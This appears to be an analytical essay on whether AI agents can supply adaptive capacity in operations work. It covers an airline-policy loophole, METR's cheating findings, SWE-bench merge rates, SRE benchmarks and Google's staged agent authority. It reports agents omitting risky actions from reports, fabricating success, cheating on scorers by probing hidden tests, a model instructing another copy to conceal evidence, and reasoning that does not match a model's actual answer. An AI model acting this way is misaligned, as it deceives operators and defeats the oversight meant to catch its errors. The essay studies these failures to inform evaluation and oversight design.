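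The evidence suggests that operators shouldn't rely on agents' summaries alone. Jha's agents often left risky behavior out of their final reports, some of Zhao's coding agents fabricated evidence of success, and Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback. More recently, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges fabricated research results in its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks. These reports about GPT-5.6 show that such behavior occurs, but not how often.

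Like a summary written afterwards, the reasoning that a model writes while it works can be misleading, though it may seem more trustworthy. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic shows the model attempting a math competition problem. The model arrived at the fraction 27,903/32,768 and only had to add the two numbers, which would have given 60,671. Instead it wrote 237, the correct answer, which could not have followed from its written steps. Anthropic suspects that the model had memorized the answer because reworded questions and answers from the competition were in its training data. An engineer who reads an agent's reasoning to find out why it did something should therefore treat it as a clue.

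A model's written reasoning is still a valuable clue to its intentions. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models against this reasoning, since such training would pressure a model to conceal its intentions. For much the same reason, hospitals that want to hear about workarounds avoid punishing the staff who report them. Petersson and colleagues note that what people disclose depends on trust and perceived fairness. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models showed far less bad behavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. Managers who pressed for compliance and then stopped hearing about workarounds would have a similar reason to worry.

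### The airline ticket

Claude Opus 4.5 improvised in a much-discussed case from τ²-bench, a test built by Sierra in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. An airline customer wanted to move a flight booked in basic economy. The policy didn't allow changes to basic economy flights, but it let every passenger change cabin, and passengers in higher cabins could change their flights. The agent worked out that the customer could pay for an upgrade and then move the flight. The test counted only a refusal as correct, so it scored this as a failure.

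Anthropic's accounts of the behavior differ in tone. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but adds that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or objective in an unintended way. The system card calls the solution a loophole that conflicted with the policy's apparent intent. The card also describes a variant in which the agent moves the customer back to the cheaper cabin afterwards, and a second loophole in which the agent cancels the booking and makes a new one.

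Whether any of this was skilled adaptation depends on why the airline forbids the change. Airlines generally restrict their cheapest tickets and charge more for flexibility. Suppose a basic economy ticket costs $150, an economy ticket costs $210, and fares haven't changed since the booking.

| Route | Extra cost to the customer | Result for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade, then move the flight | $60 | It sells flexibility at the normal price |
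| Upgrade, move the flight, downgrade with a refund | $0 | It gives flexibility away |
| Cancel without a refund, then rebook | $150 | It sells a second ticket |
| Cancel with a refund, then rebook | $0 | It gives flexibility away |

If the airline wants to be paid for flexibility, only the workarounds that include a refund defeat that purpose. If it has another reason, such as avoiding the work of handling changes on cheap tickets, even the paid upgrade may be unwelcome. A designer would also need to know whether the airline lets its human staff suggest the upgrade, whether the agent told the customer the price, and whether anyone at the airline could see what it had done.

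In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whom the model was supposed to be aligned to. The agent worked for the airline but dealt with the customer. In one case the simulated customer had to reschedule after a death in the family, and the agent's reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking". Anthropic thinks empathy appeared to drive the behavior. Nobody asked a manager, who might well have approved an exception for that customer.

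The paid upgrade looks like good service, since a clerk could openly offer it at the desk. The round trip through a higher cabin looks like evasion, because its only use is to obtain something the airline charges for. But the published reasoning doesn't show that the agent distinguished between them. In it, the agent compares the policy's clauses and finds a route the wording allows, without considering why the airline forbids the change.

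When Anthropic clarified the wording to state that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification, the agent stopped using the loopholes. Anthropic also corrected the airline test, and Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. The rise doesn't show how often the agent had used loopholes, because the corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and the grading.

### Cheating on the scorer

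The agent in the airline case lost points for helping the customer, but an agent can also gain points without doing the work. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol for its time-horizon series in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

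The result depends on how one counts these attempts. Suppose that in ten attempts an agent succeeds honestly five times, fails twice and cheats three times. The table shows its success rate under three ways of counting, next to METR's actual estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success in the example | METR's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 5/10 = 50% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
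| Leave those attempts out | 5/7 = 71% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 8/10 = 80% | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR's estimates vary much more than the percentages do because they depend heavily on the longest tasks. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of those tasks.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but METR considers none of the three figures robust. The 11.3-hour figure is the closest of the three to measuring how long a task the agent can complete in the way its user asked. It may understate what the agent can do, because an agent that copies the answer never shows whether it could have worked it out. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats, which fits what Anthropic found when it reworded the airline policy. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before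 publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

An agent can also pass a test honestly and still produce work that its users would reject. Programmers propose changes to a shared project as pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide which ones to merge. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 real software problems, uses automatic tests instead of maintainers' reviews. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them.

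Maintainers' judgments vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted about 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. An agent with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 32%, roughly 24 percentage points below the five models' test pass rate of about 56%. Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the Claude models. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

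This is a gap in the tests more than a failure of the agents to adapt. The tests covered only part of what maintainers want. The agents also had one attempt without feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems. However, it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

In an earlier study, METR compared test results with its own staff's reviews of one model's code on 18 tasks. The newer study covers 95 tasks and has real maintainers review the code, but the changes are much smaller. The human versions average 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better. METR found only weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores.

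For the web shop, a passing test means that the code did what somebody thought to check. The shop's engineer has to maintain that code next year, and no test measures how easy that will be.

### People and agents as improvisers

A clerk at the airline's desk could have found the same upgrade route as the agent. The clerk would probably know more about its purpose, having heard managers complain about customers who exploit cheap fares or seen a colleague get approval for a bereaved passenger. With only the written policy and whatever its training text contained about airlines, the agent can probably guess why basic economy exists but not know what this airline tolerates.

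The clerk also risks losing her job over a bad workaround, and a pilot who improvises badly may die. Such risks restrain people, although they can make them timid or secretive. An agent has no job or body to lose. Its training can give it tendencies that resemble having something to lose, but these may lead it to pursue the score over the purpose, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the clerk's exception goes wrong, the airline can ask her to justify it, and she will remember the conversation. An agent can also give an explanation, but it may not match the actual cause, and an agent without memory won't carry the conversation into its next episode. The people who chose the agent's permissions therefore have to answer for its improvisations. Somebody should decide beforehand who is responsible, because a failure can be blamed on either the developer's model or the operator's prompt.

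An agent's work is easier to inspect than a person's. Skilled people make difficult work look easy and may hide their shortcuts from managers, but an agent's log contains every command for as long as the operator keeps it. Somebody still has to read the log, and a workaround can spread faster than anyone reads. Suppose 1,000 customers a month ask to change a basic economy ticket. If clerks give one in 50 of them the $60 flexibility for free, the airline loses $1,200 a month. An agent that has found a way to do the same may do it for everyone who asks, costing the airline $60,000 a month.

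### Tighter rules or guided discretion

One response is to write better rules. Anthropic recommends that operators make policies precise enough to close loopholes, especially when they want to prevent an outcome rather than just one way of reaching it. Rules are easy to change and test, and in the airline case the new wording worked.

But somebody had to notice the loopholes before anyone could close them. The upgrade route came from two clauses that each looked reasonable alone, and a longer policy has more clauses that could combine in this way. The new wording also rules out the paid upgrade, which might have suited both the customer and the airline. Because the new wording worked by telling the agent the intent behind the rule, its success supports explaining rules to agents as well as making the rules stricter.

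The other response is guided discretion, in which the operator explains the purpose of its rules, lets the agent improvise where mistakes are easy to undo, and reserves irreversible actions for people. The web shop's agent might restart services, restore old code or try a repair on a copy of the database without asking. It would need approval to delete data, email customers or change the tests used to check its work. Test changes are easy to undo, but they need approval because they remove a way to notice other mistakes. The scaffold should enforce these limits through permissions, because the agent can reinterpret instructions in its prompt just as it can reinterpret a ticket policy.

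Giving the agent discretion also has drawbacks. It relies on the agent's judgment, which varies between models and tasks. It isn't always obvious which actions can be undone, since a deletion is reversible only while a good backup exists, and a thousand small refunds are hard to reclaim. If too many kinds of action need approval, the engineer will start to approve them without reading them.

Guided discretion with firm limits seems better for most operators, because their situations vary too much for rules alone. Detailed rules suit work that rarely changes and where one mistake would be intolerable. An airline that checks its agent's refunds every day can also allow more discretion than one that checks them every quarter.

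The operator needs a record of where the agent departed from the plan. The scaffold should produce this record from the log, since agents leave things out of their summaries. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, stress that comparing the plan with the work doesn't require assuming that either is right. An agent that skips a planned test payment once may have been careless, but if it skips it every Friday because the provider's test service is always down then, the engineer should change the plan.

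## Whether AI can supply the adaptive capacity that people supply

An engineer who sees that the release plan no longer fits Friday evenings, and changes it, supplies adaptive capacity that neither the plan nor the agent had. Woods thinks working systems generally depend on people making such adjustments. In his account, automation is competent within a certain range of conditions but brittle at the edge of that range, where people, given the right help, provide the extra capacity that prevents a collapse. He also argues that the developers of each new wave of automation, including the AI of the 1980s, discounted the brittleness of earlier waves because they wrongly believed that newer algorithms had overcome it.

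### An empirical regularity or a law

Woods's assumptions that resources are finite and change continues imply that every automated system has limits, and that every person and team does too.

Woods's theory does not require that people make up the difference, since a unit can be a program as well as a person. He also draws on biology, where organisms keep spare capacity for future surprises without human help. The claim that people make up the difference summarizes what researchers saw in places such as emergency departments and space mission control, where the alternative to people was software that could not improvise. That claim is therefore an empirical pattern, and a new kind of software could be an exception to it.

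The historical argument is also weaker than it sounds, because there have been only a few waves and people tend to remember the technologies that disappointed them. Elevators once had attendants, and hardly anyone now thinks automatic elevators are brittle, though a technician still has to free trapped passengers. In *What do we do, now that we're happy?*, a talk to engineers who run online services, Murphy (2025) observes that almost everyone imagines their own specialty is immune to automation, and that they are probably less immune than they think.

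Researchers could test Woods's claim by giving the same incidents to agents alone, people alone and mixed teams, including some incidents that nobody had prepared for. If he is right, agents alone will collapse more often than mixed teams on the unfamiliar incidents. If they didn't, over many such incidents, his claim would be false for that kind of work. The researchers would have to record all human help, because an agent can look self-sufficient when an engineer has restarted a server for it.

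Nobody seems to have run that exact experiment, but software incident response comes fairly close to a test case. Engineers on call receive an alert, work out what is wrong, stop the damage, and later remove the cause. This work is part of a wider field called site reliability engineering (SRE). Companies already use agents for incident response, and researchers can stage failures in a copy of a real system.

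### Designing agents as partners

In his 2025 slides, Woods asks how to design agents as partners in joint activity, meaning work that several people and programs must coordinate while events disrupt it. He lists five lines of development. The web shop examples are invented.

| Proposal | In the web shop |
|---|---|
| Study how automation helped or hindered in past incidents | Review what the agent did in each failed release, including the ones that ended well |
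| Manage the changing configuration of agents and people | Show who may currently change the database, and let the engineer reassign that quickly |
| Draw "What's Next" diagrams of what each agent will do, given other events | Display that the agent will restart the payment service in two minutes |
| Adapt before saturation, using capacity for maneuver | Have the agent ask for help while it still has untried repairs |
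| Test joint activity under disruption | Interrupt a staged release and see whether the engineer and the agent can coordinate, then resume |

These are research directions more than tested designs. Woods mentions demonstrations of the fourth proposal in flight-deck automation and digital services, but says the diagrams exist only as custom examples, with no tools that scale. He also cites a study in which AI assistance had both helpful and harmful effects as problem difficulty varied. This is a reason to test a partnership on hard cases as well as typical ones.

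### Claude on call at Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers use Claude to investigate outages of Claude. In his conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie says Claude does not currently fix their incidents, and he points out that his reliability team is still hiring. He divides incident response into observing, orienting (deciding what the observations mean), deciding and acting, and finds Claude's ability very uneven across these stages.

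Palcuie calls Claude "superhuman" at observing. On New Year's Eve, users of Claude Opus 4.5 began to get server errors. Palcuie gave Claude the problem, along with his notes on how a request travels through the system. Claude found the crash in the image-processing code, saw that this code had been live for weeks, and pulled up some failing requests, each with exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same period, at nine a minute, with the same email pattern. The other 3,800 had never sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud and that Palcuie should stop looking at the errors.

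Palcuie says he would have filed a bug instead of calling the account-abuse team on a holiday. Claude went beyond observing by replacing the framing it had received with a better one, which is part of what Woods means by adaptive capacity.

Palcuie's talk also describes a failure. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to reprocess a whole conversation for every new word. If the cache is lost, the servers must redo a lot of work. On Palcuie's graphs, requests then roughly double when the errors appear. Each time, Claude mistakes this for a surge in demand and recommends more servers. He has corrected it six or seven times. Adding the explanation to Claude's standing instructions fixes this problem, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation again in the next unfamiliar case. He also warns that a new colleague would immediately believe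 Claude's explanation.

The two cases probably differ in where the decisive evidence was. The fraud left traces in records that Claude could query. The lost cache looked like ordinary growth to anyone who hadn't seen a cache lost before, and Palcuie had. One engineer chose both stories for a talk, so we can't tell from them how often either kind of case occurs, though he has little reason to exaggerate the failures of his employer's product.

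### Google's operations agents

Google gives its agents more authority in stages. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes levels from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where a system manages an incident from start to finish. Google's AI Operator investigates alerts as a first responder. It works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer has to approve each repair, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. If it can't find the cause, it calls a person and posts its whole investigation where that person will see it.

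The agent can't change the live system directly. A separate control program checks that each action the agent requests relates to an open incident, tests it without making changes, and looks for conflicting actions by others. If the risk seems high, the program withdraws the agent's right to act alone and sends the request to an engineer. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions at once.

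Papapanagiotou and colleagues report two gains, both from tools that inform people. In a controlled comparison at Google, suggesting a likely cause to the engineer on call cut the average time to stop an incident's effects by 10%. Dashboards that assemble the relevant evidence cut it by about 44% for the incidents they support, but the paper describes no controlled comparison for that figure. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but the paper doesn't state how many it resolved. Another Google article, *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026), demonstrates an assistant on a simulated incident with a person in charge. Google's published evidence therefore supports using AI to extend what people can do much more strongly than using it to replace them.

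### Benchmarks of diagnosis and repair

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 failures in a live test system that runs on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs across many servers. Each agent had to explain the cause and then restore the system, with three attempts at each failure. A language model graded the explanations against a checklist and agreed with a human expert on 95% of a sample of 100. Programs checked whether the system had recovered. The table gives success rates for runs without added distractions.

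| Agent and model | Diagnosed | Repaired | Both | Both, on new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 10.3% |

The last column covers 13 problems of kinds missing from earlier benchmarks, such as hardware faults and overloads that sustain themselves after the trigger is gone. When a disk returned occasional read errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application, and neither proposed checking the disk. Woods would predict this drop in performance at the edge of what a system can handle, though the sample is small. Claude Code's score rose from 28.2% to 48.7% when Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances, which should have made the task harder.

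Other tests suggest that models may diagnose a failure correctly without enough evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 recorded failures. The best accuracy was 0.78 on one application and 0.68 on another. In about three cases in ten, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. In May, leading models scored below 50% on diagnosing Kubernetes incidents in *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026). *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gave models only written incident reports, and the models often invented plausible causes. One model blamed failed file uploads on a vague backend problem when the cause was a configuration change in a load balancer. Automatic scoring still rated the answer highly because it shared many words with the correct one.

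All these benchmarks present one incident at a time. On a bad evening the web shop might have several, and nobody would tell the agent where one ends and the next begins. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, put agents in charge of a live system for 90 minutes. During the first hour they injected about sixty faults, four times as often at the end as at the start, so that about six were active at once on average. The scaffold started the agent every two minutes with all the alerts so far and its own earlier notes. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the researchers removed it. The score is

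S = 100 × the average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) / 3

where a is 1 if the agent grouped the fault's alerts correctly, b is 1 if it located the cause, c is 1 if it repaired the fault in time, and each is otherwise 0. (An attempt at a forbidden action would halve the score, but no agent made one.)

| Method | Alerts grouped | Cause located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
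| Runbook, no AI | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

Runbook, a fixed table that links each kind of alert to one action, such as a restart, came second among the ten methods. The winner, Keep-agent, uses written rules to group the alerts and a model to diagnose the problem and plan the repair. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark's policy checks rejected. It reached the correct remedy, going back to the previous version, too late for the repair to count.

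Under lighter load, the ReAct agent repaired half the faults when there were five and 18.3% when there were ten. Those faults also stayed open until the end of the run, so load explains only part of the difference. Within the long runs, more faults led the agent to write more reports (from 3.9 to 35.5 each time it started) without much more action, so it would have looked very busy to an engineer watching the message channel.

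These results count against the idea that good scores on single incidents carry over to many overlapping ones. They don't prove that people are indispensable. Tian and colleagues didn't test a human team, and few engineers could repair sixty overlapping faults in an hour. Tian's team also kept each run under $8, and neither it nor Clark's team tested the strongest models of autumn 2026.

### Whether a single agent always gets stuck

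Hochstein, in Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, argues that no single agent will ever escape fixation completely. He has seen coding agents keep pursuing an approach that isn't working, and he expects later ones to do this less. But he doubts that more intelligence will cure fixation, because very intelligent people also fixate. A team has to recover from every incident, and some will defeat any lone responder, so response needs several parties with different perspectives. One of them may simply ask how the others know the problem isn't something else.

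Clark and colleagues provide some support. In the runs they inspected, agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for. Several found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to that anomaly.

Yet agents repaired the system in 22% to 62% of cases where their diagnosis was wrong, depending on the agent and the conditions. In some of these cases the agent saw that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. In others it applied a familiar remedy that happened to work, so the 62% overstates how often agents changed their minds. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one.

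If "always" means in every incident, then, it is false, and Hochstein doesn't claim that. If it means that the risk never reaches zero, no run of successes could disprove it. The practical question is how often an agent gets stuck. If it does so in a share f of incidents, the chance of at least one such case in n incidents is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

An agent that handles 200 incidents a year, with a 1% chance of getting stuck in each, has an 87% chance of getting stuck at least once that year. If the chance per incident is 0.1%, the yearly chance is 18%. A web shop might accept an 18% chance, but a hospital might not accept either.

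His argument also doesn't establish that any of the parties must be human, and he says the team could consist of people, AI or both. A second agent helps only if it doesn't repeat the first agent's mistake, and copies of the same model often do repeat it. A human engineer has different experience from the model's, although she can fixate too.

People and agents who work together need common ground, the shared and current understanding that lets them coordinate. Suppose the agent tells the engineer at 6:00 that the database is healthy, and at 6:04 a colleague restores an old version of it. The 6:00 summary is now wrong, but she may still act on it at 6:10. This is why Hochstein calls maintaining common ground active work. A tool that summarizes an incident on request helps someone who has just joined, but an incident manager has to notice when a responder is working from old information and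 interrupt. Noticing this requires some idea of what each person believes.

As far as Hochstein could tell, none of the products he knew of, including tools from PagerDuty, Datadog and Microsoft, tried to do this. He didn't claim a full survey, and a vendor replied under his post that it was building such a system. Google's control program does part of this by checking for conflicting actions, and AI Operator's posted history gives an engineer a better start, but neither alerts her when what she believed ten minutes ago is out of date. Vendors seem not to have built this yet, and I see no argument in the post that a model couldn't do it.

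### What AI adds

Agents already have some capacity that people lack. An agent can query every server at once and read thousands of log lines without getting bored. Google's alert assistants gather changes, dependencies and similar past incidents within about two minutes. Google also uses a model to sort complaints from social media and support requests, and this has revealed outages that its ordinary alarms missed.

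Agents don't get tired, either. People often lose sleep to supply part of their adaptive capacity. Palcuie describes engineers who get a call at 3 a.m. and another at 4:30, and then have to look presentable at a morning meeting.

Surge capacity may be the best argument that AI can supply adaptive capacity. Fire departments pay for crews that mostly wait, whereas an operator can start ten more copies of an agent in seconds and pay only while they run. The best configuration in Tian's study cost $0.72 in model calls for 90 minutes. For a task that divides well, such as searching the logs of forty services, the added copies are extra capacity in Woods's sense, and hardly any company could afford to keep enough people on staff to match them.

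However, the demand for adaptive capacity is also rising, partly because of AI. Google's engineers describe organizations that aim to be up to four times as productive with AI coding tools. When dozens of changes go out in quick succession, the simplest repair, restoring an earlier version, becomes risky because it may also remove a recent security fix. Palcuie worries that cheaper software will lead to more software, more complexity and more incidents. This added demand could use up the extra capacity before anyone notices a benefit.

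### When the responder depends on what has failed

According to his conference biography, Palcuie has to fix Claude without its help when it goes down. His employer presumably plans for this, but the people running the web shop may not have noticed that they have a similar problem.

Suppose the shop has 60 incidents a year and the model behind its agent is unavailable 1% of the time. If the model's outages are unrelated to the incidents, the agent will be unavailable for an average of 0.6 incidents a year. But suppose six of the 60 incidents come from failures at a cloud company whose servers the model also needs. The agent will then be unavailable for all six and about 1% of the other 54, or roughly 6.5 incidents a year. That is about eleven times as many as if the outages were unrelated, even though the model's overall availability is still close to 99%.

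Woods cites the Amazon cloud outage of October 20, 2025, in which one breakdown cut off many seemingly unrelated services. Murphy expects AI to concentrate risk further, because during a disruption more companies will rely on a few central platforms with "correlated ways of responding". Surge capacity has the same weakness. If a cloud failure affects 10,000 companies, all of them will want extra copies in the same minute. A second model from another provider would help, as long as it doesn't depend on the same cloud.

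### Restricted authority and lost practice

Google's restrictions on its agents are sensible, because an agent can spread a mistake faster than a person can. But they also reduce what an agent can contribute at the limits of what the system was designed to handle. An agent that may only apply approved repairs can't invent one, even if it has understood the problem. And during a catastrophic outage, when extra capacity matters most, the Red Button lets engineers revoke the agents' right to act alone, which leaves Google relying on people.

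It is odd, then, that Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills artificially. They expect engineers to move on to designing safety limits and checking the agents' work. They may be right about skills that nobody will need again, but a person who presses the Red Button has to know what to do next.

Engineers can quickly lose practice when an agent handles most incidents. If the web shop's three engineers share 60 incidents a year, each handles 20. If the agent resolves 54 of them, each engineer is left with two, both of which the agent failed to resolve. Palcuie worries that junior staff would never get to learn on the easy incidents. He also worries that a small team, which would remove the cause of a fault that kept waking it, may not bother if the agent handles the fault overnight.

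These are predictions, and neither Palcuie nor Murphy gives measurements of lost skill among engineers. Murphy leaves open whether incident response is more like long division, which most people can safely forget, or like surgery. The web shop could test for lost skill by staging an incident every few months with the agent switched off and timing how long each engineer takes to reach the correct diagnosis. Engineers might also slow down because the system has become harder to understand, so the shop should have some of them keep handling routine incidents by hand and compare the two groups. With three engineers, this would give only weak evidence, but Google has enough engineers to do it properly.

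### Replacing people, extending them or holding them in reserve

| Arrangement | Ordinary incidents | Surprises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people | Agents | Agents | Nobody can take over |
| Extend people | People with agents | People with agents | People may accept a plausible wrong diagnosis |
| Hold people in reserve | Agents | People | People arrive late and out of practice |

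Replacing people with agents already makes sense for narrow jobs where a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo, such as restarting a stalled report. For whole services, the benchmark results are too low and depend too much on familiar failures. If later agents handle new kinds of failure as well as familiar ones, including when several occur at once, they will be an exception to Woods's regularity and this judgment should change.

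Holding people in reserve delays their response and gives them less practice. In Clark's test without distractions, Claude Code took an average of 12 minutes per repair, counting runs that timed out as 30 minutes. If the shop's engineer is called only after the agent fails, she loses the time it spent trying and starts on a harder problem, in a system the agent has been changing.

Extension avoids the delay if the agent and the engineer start at the same time. Palcuie's team gives the alert to Claude immediately, so an engineer who reaches a computer five or ten minutes later already has the first evidence. The agent gathers evidence, which is what it does best, and leaves the interpretation to someone who may remember the last time a cache was lost. However, she may simply agree with whatever the agent proposes. Asking it for several possible causes, each with an observation that would rule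 it out, gives her something to check.

It also doesn't save the engineer much sleep, since she still has to get up. As a compromise, the web shop could let the agent handle a short list of reversible repairs overnight and have it call the engineer immediately for anything else. During working hours, the engineers could take every third incident without the agent's help. If all 60 incidents fell in those hours and each of the 20 took 20 minutes longer, this would add less than seven hours of work a year.
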